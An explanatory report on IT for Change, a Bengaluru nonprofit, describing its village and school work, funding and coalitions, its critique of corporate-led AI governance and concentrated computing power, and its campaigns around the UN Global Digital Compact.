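# IT for Change: a Global South critique of corporate-led AI governance

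## What IT for Change is and how it works

IT for Change is a nonprofit organisation in Bengaluru, India, that combines research, campaigning and field projects on digital technology and inequality. It argues that a few companies and rich states control artificial intelligence and also shape the rules for it, so developing countries need binding rules, rights over data, and public infrastructure of their own. It makes this case mainly at the United Nations, from the standpoint of the Global South, a term for developing countries as a political group, mostly in Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific.

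IT for Change marked its 25th anniversary on 19 July 2025, which dates its founding to 19 July 2000. It is legally a not-for-profit society under an act of Karnataka, the Indian state whose capital is Bengaluru. It also has special consultative status with the UN's Economic and Social Council, which lets it attend many UN meetings and submit statements to them.

The mission in IT for Change's *Annual Report 2022* (2024) begins with "democratizing the control and use of digital technologies", so that people and communities can use them freely for their own empowerment. Many development projects aim to give poor people computers and connections, but IT for Change also asks who controls and owns the systems they connect to. It regards most mainstream work on technology and development as utopian about technology, an attempt to hand social services to the market, or both. It calls the alternative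 "digital justice".

### Villages and schools

IT for Change does practical work as well as the policy work that readers may know from UN documents. Many of the staff listed in its *ITfC Team* train teachers, edit audio stories in Kannada (the main language of Karnataka), maintain free software for schools or work with village women. IT for Change says it does both because it wants to frame the debate, argue for policies and have working models to point to.

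Prakriye, a field centre in the rural district of Mysuru, runs IT for Change's village work. With local women's collectives, it runs seven information centres with internet access, which serve about 60 villages. Young women from the area staff these centres, tell people which welfare schemes they qualify for and help them file claims. IT for Change's *Team 2020-21*, which includes the annual report for 2019-20, says that the work that year reached 12,000 villagers and processed 503 claims, such as those for pensions, subsidies and identity cards. Another 37 help desks in 25 villages took up 988 cases of violence against women and girls. For example, in 2022-23 the village of Tumbasoge held a session on India's rural employment guarantee, which entitles people to 100 days of paid work. Within a week, nine women went to the centre to apply for the card that the scheme requires. One woman at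 the session had never heard of the card, and another had one but did not know what it was for.

In schools, the organisation works through teachers. Its Kishori Clubs give adolescent girls a place in school to make audio and video and to talk about early marriage, safety and their rights. IT for Change reports that in 2025-26 it trained close to 500 teachers to run the clubs, and that Karnataka's residential schools department took the clubs into eight districts. A second programme trained about 100 lead teachers from all 35 of the state's school districts to use its bank of audio stories in language lessons. A related project worked with childcare workers in Odisha and Jharkhand to produce around 150 new stories in Odia, Hindi and Sadri.

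IT for Change has also built some AI itself as part of its school work. The state of Kerala runs an open-source multimedia library for learning English, and officials there wanted a tool to help teachers assess spoken English. IT for Change demonstrated one that used open-source speech-to-text software and planned a trial in six schools across three districts. It calls this approach "public AI", which in its *Annual Report 2023* (2025) means publicly owned AI with local and decentralised control of the device, the code and the data. The favourable Kerala study that IT for Change cites, which it carried out with a regional teaching institute, measured the effect of the language library on pupils' English, not the effect of the AI tool.

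Almost all these figures come from the organisation's own reports, and most count activity, such as people trained or claims filed, rather than lasting effects. A partial exception is an independent evaluation of a five-year project on women in India's digital economy, funded by the European Commission. It credited the project with a "significant contribution" to making partner organisations consider women's lived experience when they planned and designed technology, although IT for Change chose which passages to quote.

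### Who runs it

Anita Gurumurthy, a founding member, is executive director. She leads the research on data and AI governance, platform regulation, and feminist approaches to digital policy, and much of the organisation's public argument appears under her name. Loughborough University London's page *Anita Gurumurthy* lists her outside appointments, including the UN Secretary-General's 10-Member Group, which advises on technology for development, and a Paris Peace Forum working group on algorithmic governance. In 2025 she co-led the digital strand of Think20, the network of think tanks that feeds proposals to the G20 large economies.

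Nandini Chami, the deputy director, works on research and policy engagement. She has co-written many of the policy papers with Gurumurthy and supports the Mysuru field centre. In December 2025 she addressed the UN General Assembly for the organisation. Gurumurthy Kasinathan, another founder, is the director in charge of education technology. Gurumurthy is his given name and his co-founder's surname, so the two are easy to confuse. Before IT for Change he worked at the Azim Premji Foundation, a large Indian education charity, which placed him in a policy unit of Karnataka's education department.

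Parminder Jeet Singh is the fourth name that recurs in the organisation's history. He was executive director jointly with Gurumurthy in 2020-21 but no longer holds the post. The World Economic Forum's profile *Parminder Jeet Singh*, which has a 2024 copyright line, says he was executive director "till recently", without giving a date for the change. It also calls him a "digital society researcher" who works on the governance of platforms, data and AI, which suggests an independent role. IT for Change sent him to a G20 civil society dialogue as its representative in July 2022 and listed his newspaper articles of April and May 2023 among its own publications. He therefore probably stepped down in 2023 or 2024, though the listed articles do not prove that he was still executive director when he wrote them.

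### From internet governance to AI

The organisation's route to AI began with the World Summit on the Information Society, which the UN held in Geneva in 2003 and Tunis in 2005. ICANN's *Parminder Jeet Singh*, a short biographical note, dates IT for Change's activity in this field to 2004. The summit was supposed to be about technology and development, but governments spent much of it arguing over who should run the internet.

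Two terms from that argument recur throughout IT for Change's later work. A process is *multilateral* when governments decide, usually with one vote or voice per state, as in the UN General Assembly. It is *multistakeholder* when governments, companies, technical bodies and civil society (non-governmental groups of all kinds) decide or advise together. ICANN, which coordinates the internet's domain names, is multistakeholder, as is the Internet Governance Forum, a yearly UN discussion meeting that came out of the Tunis summit and takes no binding decisions. Singh was a special adviser to the Forum and sat on UN working groups on its reform and on international internet policy.

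An early grant shows how the organisation saw its task. In March 2007 the Ford Foundation approved $140,000 over three years for work on global internet and communications policy, under the title *Core support for the Information Society for the South project*. There was no mention yet of AI or of data as a resource.

By 2019 data had become central to IT for Change's work. According to Aspen Digital's *Parminder Singh*, Singh took part in the first Digital Economy Report, published that year by UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, and in the Indian government committee that first drafted a national e-commerce policy. He also joined an Indian expert committee on data governance. In this period IT for Change developed its idea of community data rights, the claim that a group has collective rights over data about it or produced by it. Its overview of work for 2019-20 already treats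 "platforms, data and AI technologies" as one subject for regulation.

IT for Change was working on AI before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, but generative AI made the subject a larger part of its work. In 2022 it began a project on the "AI moment" from a Global South perspective. In April 2023 Singh argued in the *Hindustan Times* for an *atmanirbhar* (self-reliant) Indian AI, and in March 2024 the organisation responded to the interim report of the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI. Gurumurthy joined a UN working group on data governance in 2025. At the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, the organisation and its partners brought together 40 people to discuss "baselines", conditions that must be met throughout the chain of work and resources behind an AI system for it to be acceptable.

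IT for Change's tone grew sharper over time. The 2019-20 overview attacks market fundamentalism, but it still opens with the aim of promoting "innovative and effective use" of information technology, which almost any development agency could have written. *Note From The Directors 2024-25* (2025) compares countries that export data and import AI to colonial India, which exported cotton and had to import cloth. IT for Change had the same concern with ownership in its earlier work on the internet, but far more money and power are at stake in AI.

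### Size and money

IT for Change is small for the range of its work, with 53 staff on 31 March 2024. More than 60% of the staff were women, and women held eight of the twelve senior posts. That year it counted 24 research outputs, 29 policy briefs and 40 media articles, many of which appeared in its own online magazine, Bot Populi.

Its income has nearly tripled in six years, before inflation. The figures below come from its published accounts, in millions of rupees.

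| Year to 31 March | Total income | Of which funds received | Personnel costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 35.2 | 29.1 | 20.6 |
| 2021 | 42.3 | 32.2 | 26.9 |
| 2022 | 62.2 | 51.8 | 37.3 |
| 2023 | 74.8 | 64.6 | 44.2 |
| 2025 | 89.3 | 74.5 | 56.9 |
| 2026 | 101.3 | 86.8 | 60.5 |

The 2026 total is a little over one million US dollars. Grants are listed as "Funds received", and most of the rest was bank deposit interest of 11.9 million rupees. The year closed with a surplus of 13.4 million rupees. The balance sheet also lists 140.8 million rupees in an "advance account", which is presumably grant money for future work. If so, the organisation has more than a year of funding in hand.

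The funders that IT for Change listed for 2022-23 include the Ford Foundation, the Bill and Melinda Gates Foundation, the European Commission, the Dutch foreign ministry, Canada's International Development Research Centre and the Friedrich Ebert Stiftung, a German political foundation with ties to the Social Democrats. The list also includes British Telecom, the Internet Society Foundation and the foundations of companies such as Cognizant, an IT services firm. It gives no amounts, but IT for Change's *Financial Statements* for 2012-13 break down receipts of 16.7 million rupees into 9.1 million from the Canadian centre, 4 million from Ford, 2.3 million from UN Women and under a million from Cognizant's foundation and UNESCO together. Foreign and international bodies supplied more than nine-tenths of the money that year. Later accounts report all grants in a single line, so they don't show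 whether the proportion is similar today.

### Coalitions and access

IT for Change has about fifty people, and half of them work with schools and villages. It is too small to claim to speak for a large part of the world by itself, so it relies on coalitions for numbers. It belongs to more than twenty networks, on subjects from trade to health data, and does the organising work for several of them.

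Two coalitions matter most for AI. The Just Net Coalition formed in 2014, when the internet was still the main subject, and brings together groups and individuals who want internet governance to serve social justice. The Global Digital Justice Forum is now the main coalition. IT for Change says it co-founded the Forum in 2023, and it has also acted as the Forum's secretariat. By 2025-26 the Forum had more than 45 member organisations, mostly from the Global South. Its first large task was the Global Digital Compact, the non-binding UN agreement on digital cooperation and AI that governments adopted in September 2024.

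IT for Change takes positions both in its own name and jointly with the Forum, and the two are closely linked. In February 2024 it sent its own written comments on the draft of the Pact for the Future, the wider UN agreement to which the Compact belongs. That same month, it and the Forum issued a joint statement on the draft. To find out how many groups support a particular demand, a reader has to check who signed the document. In 2025 the Forum collected endorsements from over 100 organisations and individuals for the campaign "Digital Justice, Now!", but these show support for that campaign's demands, not for everything IT for Change has proposed elsewhere.

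IT for Change produces some of its texts through longer collaborations. Between August 2021 and December 2022, it worked with DAWN, a network of feminist scholars and activists from the Global South, to bring together 36 people from Asia and the Pacific, Latin America, the Caribbean and Africa. The group wrote a Declaration of Feminist Digital Justice, which the two organisations launched at a UN meeting on the status of women in March 2023.

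Besides working in coalitions, IT for Change does a good deal of quiet work with officials. India's agriculture ministry has repeatedly asked it for advice on AgriStack, a national system of farm data, and the government's planning body, NITI Aayog, invited its comments on a report about gig workers. At the UN, the Secretary-General's technology envoy and the Diplo Foundation, which trains diplomats, asked it to run sessions for the staff of national missions in New York. IT for Change says such invitations show that UN agencies and policymakers increasingly see it as a "go-to" organisation. They are good evidence that it has access to officials, but finding out whether governments wrote its ideas into the rules would require checking the texts they adopted.

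## Its case against corporate-led AI governance, and the rules it proposes

Corporate-led AI governance means rules that rest on companies' voluntary commitments, standards and ethics codes, or that companies largely shape. IT for Change thinks such rules should start with who owns the machinery behind an AI system and who did the work, but they leave this out and deal with what the finished system does to its users. Two of its staff, Shobhit S. and Sanjay (2026), make the argument most fully in an issue brief in *AI Governance from the South*.

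IT for Change defines AI as both infrastructure and a "mode of production". It is infrastructure because businesses, hospitals and ministries increasingly run on it. It is a mode of production because it organises who does which work and who keeps the proceeds, along a chain from mines and data labelling to chips, cloud services and finished models. Whoever controls a scarce link in that chain can set terms for everyone further along.

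According to Shobhit S. and Sanjay, a few firms control the scarce inputs to AI. Nvidia sells the leading AI chips with its own software, which makes switching hard. The companies that run the big search engines, shops and social networks hold the data. The same companies can outbid universities for talent. The brief cites *Financial Times* figures showing that more than two-thirds of AI researchers now work in the private sector, up from less than half in 2001.

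IT for Change argues that the harms of corporate-led AI fall on people in the Global South. Workers in India, Kenya and Lebanon label data and screen violent material for low pay. When litigation exposed the working conditions of Meta's content moderators in Kenya, the company moved the work to Ghana and kept similar practices. Data centres also use water and power that farms and households need, and in Chile the municipality of Cerrillos challenged a Google data centre in an environmental court.

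Most AI rules single out dangerous uses, so a company can comply fully while underpaying its data labellers and locking in its customers. Shobhit S. and Sanjay think a growing emphasis on "AI safety" reinforces this focus. They also say that South Africa tried to bring labour and mining into AI governance during its G20 presidency and that rich countries had the proposals weakened, though they cite only the original proposal.

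The last step of the argument is the easiest to dispute. The EU's AI Act, IT for Change's main example, sorts uses by risk, but it also puts duties on the makers of general-purpose models. They must document how much energy a model consumes, for instance, though they need not publish the figure. A defender of the Act could add that competition, labour and environmental law already exist for the rest. IT for Change's best answer is that each of those laws covers only one part of the chain in one country. For example, a labour inspector in Bengaluru can visit a subcontractor but has no power over the American company that set the price.

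### Where the 90% figure comes from

In a July 2026 joint statement, two coalitions, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, said that a handful of US and Chinese corporations "control over 90% of global AI data center capacity". The statement, which the African policy group CIPESA (2026) published, gives no source for this figure.

The likely origin is a 2025 *New York Times* report, which the NZ Herald reprinted. Its claim was narrower: US and Chinese firms run more than 90% of the data centres that *outside customers* use for AI. The report relied largely on Oxford University researchers, who went through the customer websites of nine cloud companies, three each from the United States, China and Europe. They found 87 AI computing hubs run by US companies, 39 by Chinese ones and six by European ones, which puts the combined US and Chinese share at 126 of 132, or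 95%.

This is a count of places and does not measure capacity, so a hub with a few hundred chips counts as much as one with a hundred thousand. OECD's *The geography of AI compute*, which explains the method, says it records which chips are available at each location "but not the quantity". The nine companies in the sample account for a little over 70% of world spending on public cloud services, and none of them is from India, the Gulf or Africa. The method also leaves out clusters that companies build for their own use.

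*The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, keeps the narrower wording, which refers only to data centres that others rent. The joint statement broadens this to all AI capacity.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, now has better estimates based on chip sales, company accounts and customs records. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that five US companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own over 70% of the world's AI computing power, and that Chinese companies own just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips. The five US companies' share rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the computing power added since 2022 is located in the United States and about 10% in China.

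| What is counted | US | China | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubs of nine cloud companies, end of 2024 | 66% | 30% | 95% |
| Ownership of AI chips, end of 2025 | over 70% (five companies only) | just over 5% | at least 75% |
| Location of AI chips added since 2022 | 72% | about 10% | about 82% |

Other US firms own part of the remainder, so the total by ownership could be above or below 90%. Computing power is concentrated by any of these measures, and its ownership has been growing more concentrated. The phrase "US and Chinese" is more misleading than the 90% figure because it suggests two comparable powers, when China's companies together own less computing power than any one of the top American firms.

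A second figure, by contrast, is too low. Shobhit S. and Sanjay put 2025 investment in AI, including infrastructure, at $202.3 billion. They took the figure from Crunchbase News, which tracks the money that private companies raise from investors. Much of the spending on AI isn't funded this way. According to the report in the NZ Herald, Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta and OpenAI pledged more than $300 billion for that year, much of it for AI infrastructure.

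### Renting or building

Concentration matters less if poor countries do better by renting AI models than by building their own. Researchers at CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, write that for countries behind the technological frontier, adopting AI quickly can matter more than AI sovereignty. The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* goes further, arguing that no country is self-sufficient in AI and that a country may lose sovereignty by failing to adopt it at scale. A health ministry can rent a strong foreign model today. Building a domestic one would take years and use money that could pay for nurses, and the model might be worse.

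The argument for letting data cross borders freely is similar. Qhala, a Kenyan start-up building a language model for African languages, has no computing power nearby and rents it from data centres abroad. A strict rule that Kenyan data must stay in Kenya would stop its work.

IT for Change does not ask countries to shut out foreign technology. In *Towards Regenerative AI*, Shobhit S., Nayyar and Vaidya want domestic firms to take part in creating value rather than be insulated from world markets. The July statement rejects a single global rulebook for cross-border data flows, but not the flows themselves. The stronger reply is that someone else sets the terms of rented access. Qhala's staff cram their work into the morning, when American programmers are asleep and transfers are faster. Kenya's president was guest of honour at a White House state dinner in 2024, but months later the US government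 left Kenya off its list of countries with open access to advanced chips.

Shobhit S. and colleagues acknowledge that domestic ownership of the technology does not guarantee an end to foreign dependence or monopoly. Many "Indic" language models still run on the clouds of big American firms, and some promotion of domestic platforms has only replaced a foreign monopoly with a local one. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* supports the first point, arguing that the "sovereignty" packages Nvidia, Microsoft and others sell to governments often change the form of dependence rather than end it. Settling the question would require tracking, over several years, countries that mostly rented AI and countries that built their own, and comparing what users paid, how many local AI firms survived, and what happened when a supplier raised prices or a foreign government cut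 off access.

### Baselines and red lines

The brief is based on a roundtable held in New Delhi on 18 February 2026, alongside the India AI Impact Summit. The Global Digital Justice Forum organised it with several partners, including the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, and The Future Society, which works on AI policy. The brief lists 49 participants, eight of them from IT for Change. They split into four groups, on markets, labour, ecology and democracy, and two IT for Change employees wrote up the results. Nobody signed the brief, so it does not show that partners such as the Ada Lovelace Institute support any particular demand.

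In most AI policy a red line is a forbidden use, such as helping to build weapons of mass destruction. Shobhit S. and Sanjay keep that meaning and add another. They start from a baseline and draw the red line where a system breaches it. If the baseline requires a company to publish how much water a system uses, then a system without published figures has crossed a red line, however harmless its use. The brief has 22 headings of this kind. One pair from each area gives the flavour:

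| Area | Baseline | Red line |
|---|---|---|
| Markets | Regulators act against lock-in and anti-competitive takeovers before they do damage | No self-preferencing, bundling or exclusive deals that entrench dominance |
| Labour | Everyone who works on producing AI has enforceable labour rights | No use of contract type to deny those rights |
| Ecology | Companies disclose energy, water and materials for each system, and independent auditors check | No system without verifiable disclosure |
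| Democracy | Police and surveillance uses must be necessary, proportionate and independently overseen | No mass surveillance, including facial recognition and predictive policing |

The method works best in ecology, where the red line reverses the baseline. In the democracy section, most of the red lines are bans on specific uses, and they do not always fit the baselines. For example, one baseline allows AI in surveillance under strict conditions, while a red line bans any repurposing of civilian AI for surveillance.

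The obvious objection is that this rule is too broad. Shobhit S. and Sanjay want to forbid AI systems that don't disclose their energy and water use, but they also report that companies' disclosures do not let anyone attribute that use to a particular system. The rule would therefore bar most AI now in use. It would also apply to small public projects. Even IT for Change's own spoken-English tool for Kerala's schools would need verified figures on the energy, water and labour behind its software.

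A reasonable defence of the rule is that companies could produce these numbers, or much better ones than they publish now, and blocking deployment gives them a reason to. Shobhit S. and colleagues want to reverse the burden of proof, so that a firm must show public benefit and safety before it deploys a system. But the brief calls its baselines non-negotiable and sets no timetable, no threshold and no exemption for small systems. A regulator could test the idea by demanding system-level figures from a few large developers and seeing how long the figures take to produce and how much they cost. The red line is strict but workable if this takes a few months and modest sums, but it amounts to a ban if nobody can trace the labour behind a five-year-old dataset.

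### An example: who pays when a labeller is harmed

Suppose an American AI company needs people to tag violent videos so that its model can learn to recognise them. It hires an outsourcing firm, which hires a small contractor in an Indian town. The contractor pays local women by the task, at less than the minimum wage, and nobody offers them counselling. If a worker sues, she will usually have to sue the contractor, which may have no money or may have closed.

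The brief's third labour baseline would make all three companies jointly and severally liable. Under this old legal device, the worker can claim the full sum from any of them, and the one that pays must recover the others' shares itself. She would claim from the American company because it can pay, which would give that company a reason to check its contractors before anyone is harmed.

The matching red line is weaker than the baseline because it only bars lead firms from pushing "all responsibility" for labour protections onto intermediaries. A contract that left the American company with a tenth of the liability would breach the baseline but arguably not the red line. A separate red line on health and safety is stronger here, since it would forbid any AI system that depends on exposing workers to traumatic content without enforceable safeguards.

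The brief does not say who would enforce this. Indian inspectors and courts can act against the contractor, but most of the lead firm's money is elsewhere, and Shobhit S. and Sanjay complain that governments have weakened labour inspectorates. American courts could act against the firm if American law allowed the claim. A regulator in any large market could refuse to admit the system, which is probably the most powerful option. *Towards Regenerative AI* suggests turning to the International Labour Organization and a UN working group on business and human rights, neither of which can fine a company. The July statement calls for governments to adopt a proposed UN treaty on transnational corporations, which would help only once states had ratified it and written it into their own law.

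Employers would warn that liability leads to job losses, because a firm can automate the tagging or move it. Meta's move from Kenya to Ghana shows that this risk is real when one country acts alone. It also supports the case for holding the lead firm liable wherever the work is done. To test the employers' warning, one would look at how pay and the number of jobs changed after a large buyer accepted such liability.

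IT for Change has done its own field research on this kind of work. For *The Macro Frames of Microwork*, Gurumurthy, Zainab and Sanjay (2021) interviewed Indian women who worked through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where businesses pay people per task for small online jobs. The typical worker they describe is a small-town woman from an upwardly mobile household. Microwork is her best available choice because she needs the income and her family approves of a job she can do at home. The platform holds her to exacting rules while enjoying what they call "absolute impunity". The 2026 brief also draws on the study's finding that trained engineers end up doing repetitive labelling.

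A defender of the platform can point out that these women chose the work and that their families would have accepted little else. Gurumurthy and colleagues answer that the platform profits from those restrictions. Interviews are a good way to learn why someone takes a job, but they cannot show how common the pattern is or what the women would have done without the work. J-PAL's *Improving Female Labor Force Participation through Flexible, Internet-mediated Gig Work in India* describes a randomised trial that is better suited to the second question. Researchers offered women online tasks that paid about one rupee each, varied how flexible the terms were, and tested whether a first job made women more likely to take a later one.

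### A New Deal, and who would pay for it

IT for Change calls its positive programme ReGenAI, short for "regenerative AI". It grew out of a two-day meeting of more than sixty people in Bengaluru in the autumn of 2025. The one-page call in *ReGen AI* describes it as a "New Deal for the AI Economy". CIPESA endorsed the programme at the February summit.

The call has four headings: dignified work, diversified economies, pluralistic knowledge societies and "planetary flourishing". The longer report by Shobhit S. and colleagues makes more concrete proposals. Unions would bargain over wages and over the algorithms that set pay and dismiss workers. Governments would favour domestic AI in public purchasing, and would make large platforms share data and work with rivals' products before those platforms became dominant. Communities would help to decide what goes into a dataset and whether AI is needed.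 Public bodies would prefer small models built for one task, and in welfare, where the law already fixes who qualifies, they might use no model.

Much of this costs money, and the coalition bases its case for funding on a principle from climate law, *common but differentiated responsibilities*. Under this principle, all states share a duty, but those that caused more of a problem or gained more from it must do more. Global Digital Justice Forum's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), a submission to a UN process, calls the principle a "ground norm" for AI. The July statement applies it by calling for global commitments to pay for AI infrastructure and locally led models in the South.

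The climate analogy is weaker than it looks, because AI has no agreed unit of harm or gain and the coalition does not propose one. Climate negotiators can at least start from each country's tonnes of carbon. China is also hard to classify, since it counts as a developing country in climate talks, yet the July statement names its corporations among the dominant few. A formula based on ownership of computing power would assign nearly all the cost to the United States, which would have to agree to pay it.

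The money would mainly fund a "CERN for AI", named after the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that European governments fund together. The Global Digital Justice Forum describes a network of publicly financed research centres with a central hub, and the July statement adds computing power for researchers and innovators from developing countries. The Forum argues that private investors avoid infrastructure with high risks and low returns, so the public must pay. It gives no budget and does not say who would own the results.

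The difficulty with a public computing network is scale. Epoch AI estimates that Google alone holds computing power equal to about five million of Nvidia's H100 chips, a quarter of the world's total. Cassava, an African technology company, is spending $500 million on five data centres across the continent and expects them to meet 10 to 20% of the region's demand. A public network of that size could not train models to rival the leading ones. IT for Change would answer that it doesn't want to, since it favours small models for particular jobs. One test of that answer is whether a cheap Kannada speech model does as well in a classroom as the best general model. If it does, a modest network would achieve much of what IT for Change wants.

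### Community data rights

The oldest of these proposals concerns data. Privacy law protects individuals, but much valuable data is about groups, such as data on a city's traffic, a district's soil or the spread of a disease. In "Economic Rights Over Data", a 2019 article in the journal *Development*, Parminder Jeet Singh and Jai Vipra argued that companies own such data in practice because they collect it and the law doesn't specify who owns it. They wanted communities to hold the economic rights instead. Gurumurthy and Ashraf (2024) make the same claim for AI in *Data Considerations for the UN AI Advisory Body's Report*, arguing that communities should have sovereignty over data aggregated from them and a share of the benefits.

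Singh had a chance to turn the idea into law in September 2019, when India's technology ministry appointed him to an expert committee on non-personal data. Kris Gopalakrishnan, a co-founder of the software company Infosys, was its chair. The committee's first draft, in July 2020, recognised community rights over data, which a trustee would exercise for the group. Companies would have to share some data, and a new authority would oversee the system. After objections from industry, the revised draft of December 2020 dropped compulsory sharing between businesses and concentrated on "high-value datasets" for the public good. Parliament did not enact the scheme, and the data protection act it passed in 2023 covers only personal data.

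The hardest question for the committee was who speaks for a community. It defined "community" so broadly that almost any group with common interests could qualify. A village's crop data concerns landowners, tenants and labourers, but a trustee chosen by the landowners might sell it on terms that suit only the landowners. IT for Change recognises this problem. Shobhit S. and colleagues write that local communities have their own hierarchies, and that a locally designed system can reproduce the views of whoever dominates. They propose wide participation from the start, which they admit is slow and expensive. Trying out a few trustees would be more informative than writing further drafts, provided that someone checked whether the poorest members had a say and received any of the money.

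Critics also fear that the state will take the community's place. The committee's first draft allowed the government to demand data for "sovereign" purposes, including national security, and the 2023 act lets the central government exempt its own agencies. Under those rules, a right that officials exercise on the people's behalf may give the police another database. The coalition would pair community rights with strong protection of personal data and, in the brief, with a ban on mass surveillance. Those safeguards would have to come before community rights or alongside them, because a government that already holds the data has little reason to grant them later.

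## Its campaigns at the United Nations, and the dispute over who makes digital rules

Most of these proposals need agreement between governments, so IT for Change takes them to the United Nations. In its biggest campaign there, it pushed for the Global Digital Compact to put binding duties on technology companies, and in 2024 its coalition argued publicly with some of the engineers who built the internet.

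### Two years of drafts

In 2023 fifteen organisations, among them IT for Change, Oxfam International and the union federation Public Services International, called for binding international rules on AI, human rights online and content moderation in the Global Digital Justice Forum's *Submission of Inputs for the Global Digital Compact*. They also proposed a "digital development tax", a compulsory charge on dominant digital companies based on their market share. The tax and fees on domain-name sales would pay for public digital infrastructure in developing countries. The organisations also wanted foreign AI companies to meet a country's transparency and accountability rules before they could sell there.

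UN Secretary-General António Guterres then published his own plan for the Compact, and five IT for Change staff responded to it in Bot Populi, the organisation's magazine. They agreed with him that self-regulation was not enough, but thought his remedies were also largely voluntary. He relied on a non-binding UNESCO model for regulating platforms and on the UN's guiding principles for business, which they thought too weak to change how companies behave. He also left the hard questions about data to a separate agreement that governments might reach by 2030.

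Guterres wanted a Digital Cooperation Forum where states, companies and civil society would review progress together, but few participants in the debate liked the idea. IT for Change's staff doubted that open discussion would lead to decisions, and asked who would pick the non-governmental members. Guterres had cited the International Labour Organization as a model, but its member states nominate the workers' and employers' representatives under settled rules. ICANN and two regional internet registries objected that the plan treated engineers as part of civil society and gave them no voice of their own, according to TechRadar's *UN excluding tech experts from the future of internet governance, experts warn*. Governments left the forum out of the Compact.

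Sweden and Zambia led the negotiations and circulated a first draft in spring 2024. Gurumurthy, Chami and two colleagues gave it a mixed review in a paper for the South Centre (2024), an intergovernmental think tank of developing countries. They saw value in its proposals for UN guidance and "soft law" (non-binding norms) on data and AI, because a binding agreement on new rights was unlikely soon, and they welcomed the proposed international scientific panel on AI. But they objected that the draft treated freer data flows as good for every country and offered poor countries little in AI beyond adapting existing models to local data. They also wanted states to have a duty to stop their companies from violating rights abroad.

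The next draft, of 15 May, was softer on AI. The first draft had aimed to "govern emerging technologies, including AI, for humanity", but according to Digital Watch's *Revised version of Global Digital Compact draft made available* (2024), the new one aimed only to "enhance international governance" of them. The coalition wanted stricter rules. In its July comments on the wider Pact for the Future, summarised in IT for Change's *Global Digital Justice Forum's Input to Rev 2*, it asked for a binding duty of care that would make transnational corporations protect human rights along their whole value chains.

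By the fourth revision, the complaint also covered soft law. A long critique in Bot Populi argued that powerful countries and Big Tech had dominated the many global initiatives on digital policy, which had produced only "neoliberal soft law prescriptions". IT for Change had praised UN guidance in April, but the two positions are fairly consistent, because the critique attacked bodies in which companies help to write the norms. It also listed four "non-negotiables": public money for infrastructure, each state's freedom to set its own policy on data flows, labour and environmental rights in AI production, and clear rules on who takes part in future decisions.

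On 22 September 2024, governments adopted *The Pact for the Future*, with the Compact annexed, without a vote (UN General Assembly, 2024). The table compares five of the campaign's demands with the result.

| Subject | What the campaign wanted | What governments adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Big Tech | Binding duties and corporate liability | A non-binding text that calls on companies to respect human rights and apply the UN's guiding principles |
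| Digital development tax | A compulsory charge on dominant companies | Nothing |
| Public finance | Firm international commitments to fund infrastructure | Mixed public and private finance, and voluntary options for AI training and skills |
| Data governance | Collective data rights and national control over cross-border flows | Support for data flows "with trust", and a working group to study benefit-sharing, among other things |
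| Human rights | Labour and environmental rights throughout the AI value chain | Support for all human rights, including the right to development, but no enforceable rights for AI workers |

The tax is the clearest defeat, because Guterres had proposed one too. The closest IT for Change came to success is a passage where governments say that fair inclusion in the digital economy requires tackling concentrations of technological capacity and market power. It had argued this for years, but so had others, and Gurumurthy and her colleagues had already acknowledged the first draft's attempt to address the concentration of power.

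IT for Change says it co-organised two events in New York "to influence discussions" on the Pact and the Compact, and it lists the governments of Colombia and Portugal among those involved. The events took place on 21 September, the day before adoption, which was too late to change much in the text. They may have helped with the follow-up, and they show that the organisation could get officials to attend. Crediting it with a clause in the Compact would require evidence that the wording entered a draft after IT for Change proposed it, and ideally confirmation of the source from a negotiator.

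Alison Gillwald, who heads the think tank Research ICT Africa, told TechCentral (2024) that governments had dropped parts on climate change from the final text, but that the agreement was still a "peg in the ground" on which to build. Gillwald had publicly supported the coalition's position during the negotiations, so this is a friendly assessment.

### The engineers' letter

On 1 July 2024, Appelquist, Baron, Beeman and colleagues (2024) warned in *An Open Letter to the United Nations* that some proposals for the Compact "can be read to mandate more centralized governance". Nearly forty people signed the letter, including Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the World Wide Web, and Vint Cerf, who helped design the internet's basic protocols.

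Appelquist and colleagues based their argument on how the internet works. It consists of many networks that each join for their own reasons, and it has no centre of control. Its technical standards come largely from two voluntary bodies, the Internet Engineering Task Force and the World Wide Web Consortium, where engineers work by consensus. Appelquist and colleagues consider this lack of a centre essential, and argued that imposing a hierarchy on technical matters would damage the internet. They also complained that states were negotiating the Compact among themselves and gave everyone else only weak ways to take part.

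Encryption is the clearest example of the danger. Suppose a group of governments wants every messaging app to scan private messages before sending them. Today each can try to force this on the companies it regulates, but it can't write the requirement into the standards that everyone else uses. If a UN body set binding technical standards by majority vote, those governments could do so with enough allies. Many UN members censor the internet heavily, and each would have an equal vote. On the day the Compact was adopted, Russia proposed an amendment to the Pact against UN interference in states' domestic affairs. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *Global Digital Compact adopted by UN Member States* (2024) lists Belarus and North Korea among the amendment's sponsors. The Assembly refused to consider it, but a binding standards body would give such coalitions many more chances to win a vote.

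In August, the coalition replied that the engineers' fears were "misplaced and alarmist" because the draft told governments to work with companies, engineers and civil society, according to IT for Change's *Global Digital Justice Forum's rejoinder to the Open Letter*. It also denied that internet governance had ever been as bottom-up as the engineers said, and described the Compact as a "beacon of hope, however small" against Big Tech's capture of the internet. This was warmer than the criticism IT for Change was publishing at about the same time, presumably because the coalition was now defending the negotiations against people who wanted less from them.

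The coalition had the stronger argument about the text of the drafts. Appelquist and colleagues quoted no clause that would centralise anything, and in their *Press Release* (2024) they said they would give only limited replies to questions. The Internet Society, which has long defended a decentralised internet, used its *Global Digital Compact — Zero Draft Matrix* (2024) to ask negotiators to keep a passage in the first draft because of its "strong references to the multistakeholder model".

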